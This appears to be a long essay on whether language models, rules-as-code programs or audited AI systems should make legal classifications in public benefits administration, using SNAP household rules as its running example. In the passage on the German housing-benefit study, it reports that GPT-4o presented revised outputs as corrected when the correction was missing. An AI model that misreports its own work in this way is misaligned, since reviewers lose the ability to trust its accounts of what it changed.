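In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, the linguists and legal scholars Waldon, Schneider, Wilcox, Zeldes and Tobia object to treating a commercial chatbot's answers as evidence of ordinary usage. An answer to a question about "landscaping" also reflects how the company has tuned the model to be helpful and any instructions it hides from users, and the company can change these overnight. They still give guidance on using language models alongside other tools. But their criticism is a fundamental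 problem for Newsom's proposal, because a judge who types a question into a chatbot cannot tell how much of the reply comes from the way people use the word.

If a human official must make the classification, it matters what the official asks the model. A judge who asks what "landscaping" means still has to decide whether the trampoline counts. But Newsom also asked ChatGPT to make the classification itself, by asking whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and it answered that it can be. He did not rely on the answer, but a caseworker with forty files to finish would find it quicker to ask whether Ruth and Carl are one household than to ask what "customarily" means.

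Cautious use of a language model along Newsom's lines seems defensible when the official treats the reply as something to check, publishes her prompts, and could defend her reading without the reply. It is much less defensible for a benefits office that never publishes its prompts.

### When officials are mechanical and the law allows machines

The main objection to requiring a human is that officials often classify people without the weighing that supporters of the requirement value. In Kansas, a caseworker who has established how many meals two roommates share only has to check whether that is more than half. Nobody weighs anything when two spouses apply together. If a person can make a valid classification by following a checklist, it is hard to see why software following the same checklist cannot.

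Legislatures have also authorized machines to decide. Kerr cited an Australian statute on business names under which a computer program's decision counts as the agency's. In Austria, a government draft described by oesterreich.gv.at (2026) would provide a legal basis for fully automated official documents. Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026), commenting on the draft in *KI in der Verwaltung* for the digital rights group epicenter.works, welcomed the idea of a legal framework in principle. Australia's reform began with Robodebt, a scheme that claimed debts that many welfare recipients did not owe. It used crude income averaging and no language model. In 2023 a royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, and in November 2024 the government began consulting on one. Separate privacy amendments were passed in 2024 and are due to start on December 10, 2026. They require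 organizations to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they automate, but this disclosure does not give anyone a right to a human decision.

German law even treats some permits as granted without any decision if the authority misses its deadline. The Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026) announced a bill that would make this the rule instead of the exception, with a cabinet decision planned for the last quarter of 2026. A state that can grant a building permit this way can hardly claim that a person must make every legal classification.

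Defenders of the human official can reasonably reply that a checklist carries out a decision a human has already made. Somebody with authority in Kansas weighed the question, chose "more than half" and published it before the caseworker opened the file. Software that applies that threshold carries out the same human decision, but a language model that picks its own threshold for "customarily" does not. The caseworker can also notice something the checklist's drafters missed, such as a roommate who shares meals only because she is recovering from surgery, and take it to a supervisor. The value of this depends on whether caseworkers ever do it, and an office that punishes them for slow work has already given up most of the advantage.

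A statute that authorizes a machine to make the classification settles the question of legal power. If the statute also makes the agency answerable for the result, as in Kerr's example, Ruth has someone to appeal against. Even so, no one may have considered her side, and a defender of the human requirement can say that the legislature should not have permitted this. In a democracy, though, that argument should be made to the legislature. A court could set the statute aside only on the basis of a constitutional right or a rule such as Article 22.

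The German permits suggest a narrower version of the view that is easier to defend. An applicant who gets everything she asked for has little reason to demand that a human decide, although her neighbors may. A legislature could let software approve clear cases and require an official for every refusal. This would save much staff time and keep human judgment for the people most likely to need it. The legislature would still have to define "refusal" carefully, because an approval can also give an applicant less than she is owed. In the states with the higher income limit, treating Ruth and Carl as one household gets them approved for $51 a month between them, when Ruth alone should have received $306.

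## The view that interpretations should be published as code

A Kansas caseworker who asks whether two roommates share more than half their meals is applying a threshold that somebody else chose. Supporters of rules as code want governments to make as many of these choices as possible before any case arrives, write them as software, and publish the software alongside the legal text. A computer then applies the published logic to each case. A language model may help write the software, but it does not classify anyone.

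### Settling the meaning in advance

A language model that classifies households may interpret "customarily" slightly differently from one file to the next. Under rules as code, the officials responsible for the program choose the meaning once and put their names to it. If Ruth thinks they have misread the statute, she can point to the line she thinks is wrong. If a court agrees, the agency can correct that line and rerun every affected case, whereas a developer cannot correct a language model nearly so precisely.

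Publishing interpretations as code should appeal to people who want a human official to do the interpreting, because an official does. It should also appeal to people who mainly want an organization to answer for the result, because the agency has publicly committed itself to an interpretation. But it does not guarantee that anyone will look at Ruth's file.

A skilled coder may encode only four or five pages of legislation a day by hand, so a model that can produce a first draft is useful. Reviewers can correct a misreading in the draft once. If a model decided cases directly, it could make the same mistake in some files and not in others, and somebody would have to find the errors one by one.

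Governments have been encoding benefits law for decades. State agencies calculate SNAP benefits with eligibility software, and someone had to write into that software what counts as income or a household. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a March 2025 report by researchers at Georgetown University, quotes a state official who called updating the code in old systems "a scramble". Policy staff, technical staff or an outside vendor may write the updates. According to the report, no US government agency had made its eligibility code open source. Supporters of rules as code can therefore argue that the interpretations already exist as code, and that publishing them would only let people read them.

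### From the British Nationality Act to the French tax code

*Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the Computing Research Association, traces the idea to Robert Kowalski's group at Imperial College London. In 1986 the group wrote parts of the British Nationality Act as logical rules that a computer could run.

New Zealand revived the idea in 2018 with a three-week government project called Better Rules. Policy staff, lawyers and programmers turned parts of the country's laws on holiday pay and local property tax rebates into concept diagrams, decision charts and working code. They wanted future teams to draft the policy, legal text and code together, so that the teams could find gaps in the logic before Parliament voted. The project was a trial, and New Zealand still enacts its laws only as text.

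OpenFisca, an open-source model of the tax and benefit system, began in France in 2011. Programmers write each tax or benefit as a formula, with the dates on which it applies, and a website can run the formulas on a family's circumstances. Teams in other countries, including New Zealand, have adapted it. In France, a public benefits calculator called Mes Aides used OpenFisca to give people estimates, while the agencies that paid the benefits kept their own systems.

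Catala, a programming language from the French research institute Inria, is meant for writing the code that performs the official calculation. The programmer places each piece of code directly under the article of law it implements, so a lawyer can check the two side by side. When Catala's designers encoded the French family benefits, they found an error in the official calculator. A lawyer and a programmer later recreated the code for French housing benefits and examined choices that its programmers had made without anyone noticing. In *Programming Languages and Law*, Grimmelmann (2022) describes a related French project, M++, which produced a new language for the provisions of the tax code.

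The 2020 working paper *Cracking the Code*, from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, grouped such projects under the label "rules as code." Its definition, which the Georgetown researchers use, requires an "official version" of the rules in a form that computers can apply consistently. Few of the projects meet that standard, and COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, finds no consensus on what rules as code is. The uses that have lasted tend to involve measurable requirements. In California, for example, the company Symbium has encoded permitting rules for home solar panels.

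### The household rule in a few lines

A simplified program for the SNAP household rule, leaving out boarders and roomers, might look like this:

```
same_household(applicant, other):
    if they do not live together:                    return NO
    if they are spouses:                             return YES
    if they are parent and child, child 21 or under: return YES

    total  = applicant's meals at home, past 30 days
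    shared = those for which the two people
             bought the food together AND cooked together

    if shared / total > 0.5:                         return YES
    otherwise:                                       return NO
```

The first three checks follow the federal rule closely, but the programmer had to make choices in the lines below them. The programmer defined "customarily" as "more than half", as Kansas does, and set the period at 30 days, which would be a poor sample if a roommate had been away for three of those weeks. The word AND follows the statute, which refers to people who purchase food and prepare meals together. A programmer working from Connecticut's guidance would write OR, add a test for eating from the same supply, and drop the threshold. Ruth and Carl, who cook together three evenings a week, would then count as one household.

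The program counts only the applicant's meals, which is easy to miss. Suppose Ruth eats all 21 of her weekly meals at home, while Carl eats only five there. Their three shared dinners are 14 percent of her meals at home and 60 percent of his. If Ruth applies, the program returns two households, and if Carl applies, it returns one. Nothing in the statute suggests that the answer should depend on who applies. The programmer could fix this by counting both people's meals or by using whichever share is lower, but either fix would be another interpretation of the statute.

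A third roommate causes a different problem. Suppose Ruth usually eats with Dana, and Dana usually eats with Carl, but Ruth and Carl never eat together. The program gives a result for each pair but does not determine whether all three form one household. It also divides by zero and crashes if the applicant never eats at home, though this is the least dangerous of its errors because someone will notice it.

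Supporters of rules as code can fairly reply that these questions existed before anyone wrote the program. A caseworker or a language model would have answered them implicitly, and writing the program exposed them. An agency could learn a good deal about its own rule by writing the code, even if it never ran it.

### When different people encode the same law

According to *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024), people who encoded law long assumed they could translate it more or less literally. If they could, two competent coders should produce much the same program.

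Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, tested this with three legally trained research assistants who already worked together on an encoding project. In late 2020, each spent up to seven and a half hours alone translating four exceptions to copyright infringement from Australia's Copyright Act into a programming language called Turnip. A Turnip coder first defines terms, such as "the purpose is research or study", and then combines them into if-then rules. On average, two coders shared 4 percent of their terms and none of their rules. In the second week, the three met for two hours to agree on key terms and then encoded three other sections separately. The overlap rose to 58 percent for terms but only 1 percent for rules.

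These numbers exaggerate the disagreement about the law. The researchers compared the text of the files, so coders counted as disagreeing if they gave the same idea different names, or if one wrote "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another split it into two. After the researchers had tidied the names and repaired faulty rules, the average overlap in rules was 17 percent in the first week and 39 percent in the second. Some of the improvement in terms was guaranteed, because everyone had the agreed list in the second week. The experiment used three coders and different sections each week, so it can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

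Some of the remaining differences did concern the law. The Act lists what a decision-maker must consider when judging whether copying a work for research or study was fair. Two coders wrote these matters as obligations, and the third as ordinary conditions. One coder merged "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court has considered the two separately. A program can run without errors despite either kind of mistake.

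*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment, run in 2021, with more worrying results. Fifteen teams had up to five hours to build a small web tool from the same excerpt of US bankruptcy law. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The excerpt lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including those for fraud, child support and student loans, but student loans do not survive if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". A person may have several of these debts, and courts agree that the law treats each one separately.

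Only two of the fifteen tools gave correct and complete advice about all three kinds of debt. One of the nine teams of computer scientists built the first, and one of the six mixed teams built the second. Several teams of computer scientists built their tools on the mistaken belief that people could escape a fraud debt by enrolling in school. Other tools showed no further questions once a user reported owing child support, so they left out possible relief from student loans.

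The law students mostly understood the excerpt, but much of what they understood never made it into the program. Their outlines did not say what should happen to someone with two kinds of debt, so the programmers had to guess. One law student noticed that the finished tool jumped to the wrong question. The programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline, and the team left the tool as it was. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

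"Undue hardship" is the vague part of the excerpt, and US courts use two competing tests for it, one more lenient than the other. None of the nine computer science teams recognized the phrase as ambiguous, and six of them just turned it into a question for the user. Five of the six mixed teams used the courts' tests but made them stricter and more mechanical, and the sixth referred the user to an attorney. Adding someone with legal training stopped teams from asking users to interpret the phrase themselves, but the stricter tests most of them used instead would have discouraged people with a decent claim.

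The participants were students working for an afternoon, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to projects with large budgets and long timelines. A government with experienced staff would presumably do better. Still, thirteen teams failed on the part of the law that was supposed to be easy to encode, and the participants did not recognize the errors in their tools. An official's signature on such a program would mean little unless someone who knew the law had also tried to make the program fail.

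### Language models as drafters

Those experiments did not involve language models. The Georgetown researchers gave models several parts of the job between June 2024 and February 2025. They used the rules for SNAP and for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. They covered both programs in California, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas, but only SNAP in Alaska and only Medicaid in Oklahoma.

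They began by asking three systems ordinary eligibility questions, such as whether a foster parent in Pennsylvania qualifies for SNAP. The systems were the public versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. Two reviewers scored the answers from 1 to 5. The systems averaged between 4.1 and 4.3 for giving current information about the right state, but only 2.8 to 3.0 for completeness. The systems had the most trouble keeping to current state rules when a question depended on a specific income.

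The researchers then supplied GPT-4o with the states' own policy documents, some of them over a thousand pages long, and software that picked out relevant passages. Across 228 answers, accuracy was high, averaging between 4.2 and 5.0 depending on the state and program. Completeness was between 1.7 and 3.2. When they asked for the SNAP eligibility criteria in Georgia, the model listed an age of 53 to 59 and voluntary enrollment in a work program. It had apparently found a passage about a narrow group and presented it as the general rule. (The reviewers knew the documents but were not experts in the states' policies, so the scores are approximate.)

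The best results came when people had already decided which rules the program needed. The researchers wrote a template with blanks for values such as the income limit, and had GPT-4o fill them in for SNAP in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without passages from the manuals, it got none of the income and asset limits right. With them, it filled in nearly everything correctly, apart from one category of rules in each state. In Georgia, the passage on how long a household's approval lasts was missing from the database, and the model supplied a wrong value instead of leaving the blank empty.

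Finally, they asked GPT-4o to write a program that determines whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work, giving it the correct excerpt of the manual. A short prompt produced a program that crashed because it used the applicant's school status without asking for it. A long prompt with eight steps produced a better but still only partly correct program. The researchers expected better results from having the model summarize the policy, turn the summary into pseudocode, and then turn the pseudocode into a program, but that program did not run. Each stage had added mistakes. The summary said that people aged 51 to 59 must register, and it left out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or care for a child under six, so people who should be exempt would have to register. The pseudocode exempted every caretaker without checking whom they cared for, which would excuse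 some who should register.

GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and a current model that can run and repair its own code would be unlikely to deliver a program that crashes on a missing variable. The lost exemptions are a more lasting concern, because a program can run without errors even when they are missing. Chaudhri and colleagues write that recent advances have made models significantly more reliable at extracting structure from regulations, but they give no error rates and still consider expert validation essential.

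A 2026 study by Nguyen, Scholta and colleagues, in *Law Meets GenAI*, again used GPT-4o, but this time eighteen German law graduates directed it. They used it to turn the rules on housing benefit into application forms, process diagrams and decision trees, which programmers need before they can build a system. GPT-4o did better with forms than with diagrams. Participants could not get the same result twice from the same request, and they reported new versions that were presented as corrected but did not include the correction. One found that the output omitted the requirement to determine income for each member of the household.

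Variation in a model's output matters less when the model is used to draft than when it is used to make decisions, because officials can choose one draft and keep it. A false report that the model has corrected a mistake is a bigger problem, because a busy reviewer may believe it.

### Frozen readings, vague words and unread code

An agency that publishes its code fixes one reading of a text that a court may read differently. Witt and colleagues call encoded provisions "just one subjective interpretation" of the law. In Australia, an agency can't ask a court to approve its code beforehand, because courts rule only on actual disputes. A later judgment may change what the words mean, and the program will apply the old meaning to everyone until someone updates it.

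Chaudhri and colleagues reply that code should only support the legal text, which should prevail in any conflict. They propose that agencies gradually publish and maintain machine-readable versions of their most important regulations. Giving the legal text priority is legally right, but it helps Ruth only if she appeals, because the code determines her benefits until then. A program also offers only the outcomes its designers provided, so an agency that adopts rules as code should at least let caseworkers override the program and record why.

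Some words cannot be encoded. Legislatures write "reasonable" or "undue" partly so that courts can handle situations nobody foresaw. COHUBICOL warns against reducing legal rules to technical instructions for compliance, and sees the openness of legal text as part of how law protects people. The usual reply is to encode only what is clear. Chaudhri and colleagues consider automation suited to rules that need no human interpretation, and Witt's coders marked vague terms with an asterisk and a note that a person had to interpret them.

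With that approach, a SNAP program would identify spouses, apply the income limits and calculate the benefit, but refer ordinary roommates to an official. This would be well worthwhile because most of the calculation is arithmetic. But it would not settle what "customarily" means, and an official short of time could still ask a chatbot. If the agency instead encodes a threshold for it, the agency has made policy and should say so openly.

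Sometimes nobody discloses the interpretation written into software. Escher and colleagues recount that Colorado's benefits system asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared in no statute, regulation or guidance. Whoever wrote the question had in effect added a rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used crude income averaging, shows how much damage a legal error in software can do. Supporters of rules as code cite such cases as reasons to publish, and they are right that secrecy makes these errors harder to find. But publication does little if nobody with legal knowledge reads the code, and a language model can write more code in an hour than an agency's lawyers could check in a month.

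Agencies can make review more than a formality. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that starts from a fragment of legal text and treats the path from text to rule as an explanation of the code, so a reviewer can question one step at a time. Agencies also need test cases written by people who know the policy, which the Georgetown researchers lacked. Past hearing decisions would be a good source, because they record situations that have already confused someone. In the United States, an agency usually has to publish a draft of a binding rule and consider comments on it. An interpretation such as "more than half of meals over 30 days" arguably deserves the same treatment when it enters a program that every caseworker must use.

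Even a perfect program needs facts as input. The household program needs a number of shared meals, and if the agency has a language model read the file and supply that number, the model is again classifying Ruth. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and Satoh, in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (2025), gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite a similar task, identifying legally relevant circumstances in short descriptions of trade secret disputes and credit card applications. The models did well with concrete circumstances and worse with complex ones that depended on context. Models had also written the descriptions, so real case files would probably be harder.

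## The view that tested performance should earn a model authority

An agency that has a model count Ruth's shared meals already relies on it to find facts. Some people would go further and let the model decide whether she is a household of one, if tests show that it does this at least as well as the staff. The agency would widen the model's role as evidence of its performance came in, perhaps starting with drafts that a caseworker checks and later letting the model decide ordinary cases alone.

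People who hold this view compare the model with a state's existing officials. According to USDA (2026), the national payment error rate in SNAP was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, above the 6 percent threshold that Congress set. FOX 4's *USDA* (2026) reports that overpayments and underpayments came to $10.1 billion. Applicants caused some of these errors by misreporting their circumstances, and a model reading the same forms would repeat them. The rate also leaves out people in Ruth's position, because it covers benefits that states paid, not applications they wrongly refused. Still, anyone who rejects a model for its mistakes ought to say how many the staff make on the same files. Officials are also slow and expensive, and two of them may classify the same household differently.

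Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that Congress already gives power to bodies that their overseers do not fully understand when it creates expert agencies. Courts cannot redo an agency's science, so they check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Caputo was writing about using AI to govern AI, and he would allow delegation only for limited purposes, with some decisions perhaps reserved for people. He adds that a fault, once found, may be easier to correct in an algorithm than in a person.

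Good performance does not create legal authority by itself. If ChatGPT had labeled every humanities grant flawlessly, DOGE would still have had no authority over the grants. The defensible version of the view is that a legislature, or an agency with the necessary powers, should let a model classify people as long as it keeps passing suitable tests.

### Caputo's three proposals

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) turns this idea into rules for US agencies. By spring 2026, these agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". He thinks AI can help most where an agency matches facts to legal categories in many similar cases, as in decisions on disability benefits. He would not let AI settle conflicts of values, such as how much drug safety to trade for faster access to medicines, because an agency could pass off a political choice as a technical result.

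His first proposal is a "Model and System Dossier", which an agency would compile before relying on a model to make rules or decide cases. Ruth's agency would have to record what the model does, whether a caseworker reviews every output, and how often caseworkers depart from them. It would describe the data behind the model and report error rates by type of case and group of applicants. It would also document its attempts to make the model fail, its plan for detecting drops in performance, and every change of version. It would name the responsible officials and list anything the vendor refuses to disclose. A system that sorts mail would need much less documentation. The dossier would join the record that a court reviews, so Ruth's lawyer could challenge any gaps. Fox could have provided very little of this information for the humanities grants.

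The second proposal would require only a log entry for most updates, but for a "material" change the agency would have to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. A change could be material because it alters how many people the agency approves, which facts most influence the results, how particular groups fare, or the basic design of the system.

A model update can change a rule even when its text stays the same. If the new version of a model counts three shared dinners a week as "customarily" and the old one did not, applicants face a different rule. Caputo argues that an agency in this position has in effect amended its rule and should follow the normal procedure for amendments. That procedure includes a published draft and public comments, so it requires much more than the notice he describes for material changes in general. He would scale the process to the size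 of the change, so how much process is required depends heavily on who measures the change. Rare errors, like the one about the shared refrigerator, could also fail to trigger the process because they barely change approval rates.

Finally, Caputo wants courts to practice "deference to audit". A judge cannot usefully inspect a model's parameters, and if she asks the agency to explain a result, she may get a plausible story composed afterwards. She would ask whether the agency had compiled the dossier, tested and monitored the model, and obtained independent verification that it met the required standards. If so, she would presume the technical side of the decision was reasonable. A challenger could overcome the presumption by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the agency's tests had missed, but not by arguing that models in general are untrustworthy.

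Caputo expects all this to be cheaper than current procedure, because one audit can cover many thousands of decisions. He accepts that if auditing costs rise as fast as the models' complexity, the dossier will only add paperwork and his proposal will have failed.

### Whether the deference could survive Loper Bright

For forty years, US courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even when they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended this practice, known as Chevron deference. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies operate, requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency's reading may persuade them if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time, but it cannot bind them. Judges still defer to agencies on findings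 of fact and on policy. If Congress has given an agency discretion, for example to define a term by regulation, judges check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

Caputo argues that his proposal fits this ruling because judges would rely on proof that an agency had followed procedures set by law, rather than defer to its claim of expertise, and would leave only the technical evaluation to others. This seems right for some of what a model does. The number of meals Ruth and Carl share is a fact, and a judge could reasonably give weight to a good audit of how the model extracts such facts from files.

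The meaning of "customarily" is a question of law. Suppose a model in effect treats 40 percent of meals as enough to qualify, and a judge reads the word to require a majority. An audit showing that the model applies that threshold with perfect consistency would be no defense. It would also do little to persuade the judge, since nobody wrote down a reason for choosing 40 percent.

Much legal classification falls between these two questions because it applies a settled meaning to settled facts. In 1944 the Supreme Court deferred to a labor board's conclusion that newsboys were "employees", but in *Loper Bright* it described such deference as limited to fact-heavy determinations and inconsistent even in those cases. The Court's *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026) concerned such a question. A hitman in El Salvador had shot two of Douglas Urias-Orellana's half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole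 family. The immigration judge believed Urias-Orellana's account but concluded that it did not amount to "persecution", so Urias-Orellana did not qualify for asylum. The justices held unanimously that a court must accept such a conclusion unless any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to reach the opposite one.

They based this on the immigration statute, however, and Urias-Orellana had not disputed the legal standard that the agency applied. As the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question* (2026) indicates, the effect of Loper Bright on mixed questions in general remains open. Deference to an audited model could therefore survive for facts, and for the application of law to facts where a statute calls for it. Congress could write such a statute for audited systems. It is much less clear that Congress could tell judges to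 accept a model's reading of the law, because the Court also traced their duty to interpret statutes to the Constitution. (Ruth's own appeal would normally go to a state court, which would apply its state's rules on deference.)

### Regulations that wait for the tools

Related proposals concern firms that have to work out their own legal duties. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) predicts that AI will bring the cost of complying with regulation so close to zero that lawmakers should stop treating that cost as an objection to regulation. He counts the cost of reading rules, assessing risks and writing reports, but not of changing a product to satisfy a rule. He goes through the EU's AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems are largely documentation, and claims that AI can do at least part of every compliance task it requires.

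Ohm acknowledges that software cannot replace a consultation that the law requires people to hold, and that ambiguous rules are hard to automate. He also worries that legislators will write laws too complex for people to follow once compliance is cheap. Ambiguity is a large exception because it makes many classifications hard. A model might draft the documentation for a high-risk system at almost no cost, but the firm first has to decide whether its system is high-risk.

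O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect more of the cost to remain, partly because some rules require human testers or a waiting period. They also worry that a regulation may take effect years before the tools that would make compliance cheap. They propose an "automatability trigger", under which a legislature passes the regulation now but it takes effect only when AI can do the compliance work accurately and at a low price. O'Keefe and Frazier usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, and they present the trigger as a bargain in which one side accepts a delay and the other commits in advance.

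Their example is a law against exporting, without authorization, AI models that cost more than $10 million to train and could substantially help someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could identify the covered models. To qualify, the system could wrongly flag at most 1 percent of the models the law doesn't cover and miss at most 1 percent of those it does. It would also have to be available to every regulated firm for at most $10,000 per evaluation and produce a summary that a person could review. All the figures are placeholders.

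The system would be doing more than paperwork, because deciding whether a model is "covered" is a legal classification. O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding firms that use an approved tool properly. Regulators might inspect them less often, or presume they had complied unless someone proved otherwise. That presumption would give the tool's answer legal force, even though the firm running it would have an interest in the result. A firm that gave the tool misleading information would lose the protection.

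### Who would certify the tool

Under the sample law, certification is up to the Secretary of Commerce. In *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), a shorter version of their argument, O'Keefe and Frazier admit that the text does not require the secretary to act and that an administration hostile to regulation could stall. A legislature could add a deadline, but that would not make a tool accurate. The dangerous capability might also arrive before a good enough tool does, leaving the law dormant when it was needed.

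The secretary would find the 1 percent limits hard to check. To be 95 percent confident that a tool misses no more than 1 percent of covered models, a tester would need about 300 models known to be covered, and the tool would have to catch all of them. Nobody is likely to have 300 AI models known to help amateurs make pathogens, and building them for the test would create the danger that the law is meant to prevent. Even if a tool met the limits, about half of its warnings could be false. If 1,000 models went through it and 10 were covered, it could correctly flag all 10 and wrongly flag about 10 others. Benefits agencies can test tools more easily because they have decided millions of cases and can assemble a large test from them.

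Caputo proposes several layers of auditors for agencies' own models. Each agency would have an internal audit unit. Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within the government, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, would audit from outside. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI, could help set standards, and a central office would review the highest-stakes systems.

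Most of these auditors would belong to the executive branch, like the agencies they audit. Caputo describes how Trump v. Slaughter, decided by the Supreme Court in June 2026, ended the protection from dismissal that leaders of independent agencies had held since 1935. The president might dismiss an executive auditor for failing a model the president favors. This makes the GAO the most credible candidate, although Caputo notes that it would need more technical staff.

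### What an average means for one person

An audit can show that a model usually agrees with experts, but Ruth's right to benefits depends on how she buys and cooks her own food. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications. The staff would get 1,000 wrong and the model 300, including 200 that the staff would also get wrong. Switching to the model would avoid 800 of the staff's mistakes but misclassify 100 people whom the staff would have classified correctly. If Ruth is one of those 100, the model's better overall record does not weaken her claim.

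*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) makes a more general version of this argument about decisions based on statistical patterns. It holds that even a highly accurate rule should not be presumed to suit a particular person, and that whoever applies the rule must first take care to rule out that the person is an exception, with more care required when the possible harm is greater.

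Proponents can reply that caseworkers are only usually right too. Keeping them in charge would leave 800 people with errors that the agency knows how to avoid, and each of those people also has a right to a correct decision. US constitutional law already takes account of error rates. According to LexPlug's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a summary of the 1976 case, the procedure the government owes a person before taking away a benefit depends on the person's interest, the risk of error, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. The agency could also have the model pass uncertain cases to staff, which could catch some exceptions, but not those that the model confidently treats as ordinary.

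Checking every output would catch more of these cases but use up much of the saving. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) argues that agency staff must always review a model's work, and that agencies should not use a model where checking takes as much effort as doing the job themselves. Ascher is writing about making regulations, but a caseworker would also have to read most of the file to verify the number of shared meals. For public comments on a proposed rule, which can run into the thousands, Ascher considers testing a model on past proceedings that the agency has already analyzed. This would resemble Caputo's audit, though Ascher doubts that it would always be enough.

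The reply about averages is a good argument for letting a model make the first decision, but it gives no reason to rule against Ruth on appeal. If a hearing officer finds that she cooks for herself, a 97 percent score should not count against that finding. Caputo's presumption would be safest if it covered only the choice and upkeep of the system. Otherwise Ruth might have to find a flaw in a dossier, with an expert she cannot afford, when she only needs to prove that she buys her own groceries.

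### Who writes the answer key

Before anyone can score a model, someone has to decide which answers are correct. The correct answer to Ruth and Carl's case would probably differ between Kansas and Connecticut, so the same reply would pass in one state and fail in the other.

An agency could base the test's answer key on caseworkers' past decisions, but it would then reward the model for repeating their mistakes. Hearing decisions are more careful, but they cover only people who appealed. A panel of experts could decide the cases again, though if the panel has no legal authority, its agreement shows only what those experts think. If the vendor wrote the key, it would be setting the standard for its own product.

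The natural reply is that the agency should write the answer key, publish it, and invite comments on the disputed cases. Officials with authority would then have interpreted the law, and anyone could see how. At present, individual caseworkers make these judgments and may never explain them. Caputo would also require agencies to disclose and justify the value choices built into a system, such as which kinds of error to tolerate. Instead of giving contested cases a single correct answer, the agency could mark them in the key as cases the model must refer to a person.

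This answers much of the objection and brings the view close to rules as code, since a published key settles interpretations through examples instead of formulas. But the model has to extend those examples to households that weren't in the test, and no official has approved its answers for them. A court may also reject the key. If it held that Connecticut's reading of "household" was wrong, a model that had scored 98 percent against that reading would have misapplied the law to most of the people the reading affects.

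## How accurately models apply legal categories

The case for letting a well-tested model decide depends on what the tests have found. Researchers have published several benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with an answer key) for models that apply legal categories. The best models agree closely with experts on some benchmarks but are marked wrong more than half the time on others, though sometimes the answer key is at fault.

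The early benchmarks used short, tidy problems. In SARA, from 2020, a model read a few sections of US tax law and a description of an invented taxpayer, then had to decide whether a statement about the taxpayer was true or calculate how much tax she owed. LegalBench, from 2023, collected 162 tasks that legal experts helped write, such as deciding whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. On October 13, 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) leaderboard ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51 percent and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30 percent. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a margin of 0.42 points for Fable 5.1's score, so the scores are too close to rank the three models reliably.

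### Rating compliance with the AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder judgment: whether an AI system complies with the EU AI Act. The provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops it or markets it under its own name, has to assess this before selling it. Real compliance documents are mostly confidential, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 documents about fictional systems, 15 for each of eight high-risk uses, including credit scoring, exam proctoring and hiring. Each document addressed one of five articles of the Act, on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, or accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of the documents towards compliance and the rest towards a subtle violation.

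One document describes a fictional company's software for predicting traffic hazards. The company trained it mostly on data from affluent city districts. Outlying neighborhoods had about 35 percent of the road network but supplied less than 12 percent of the incident reports. The document does not state whether these facts breach the article on data, so the reader has to decide.

Six people with legal training rated the documents: two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and a student. Three of them scored each document from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high), and the researchers used the median score as the answer key. They then gave ten models the same documents, the text of the relevant article and nearly the same instructions. Only the human raters were allowed to look things up.

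### How weighted kappa works

Counting exact matches would treat a model that gives 4 where the experts gave 5 as no better than one that gives 1. The researchers therefore used quadratically weighted kappa, which penalizes each miss by the square of its size and corrects for agreement by chance:

```
kappa = 1 − [ Σ (i − j)² × O(i,j) ] / [ Σ (i − j)² × E(i,j) ]
```

Here O(i,j) is the share of documents that the experts scored i and the model scored j. E(i,j) is the share expected if the model had assigned the same scores in random order. The upper sum is the average squared gap between the model's scores and the experts', and the lower sum is the average gap, also squared, that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

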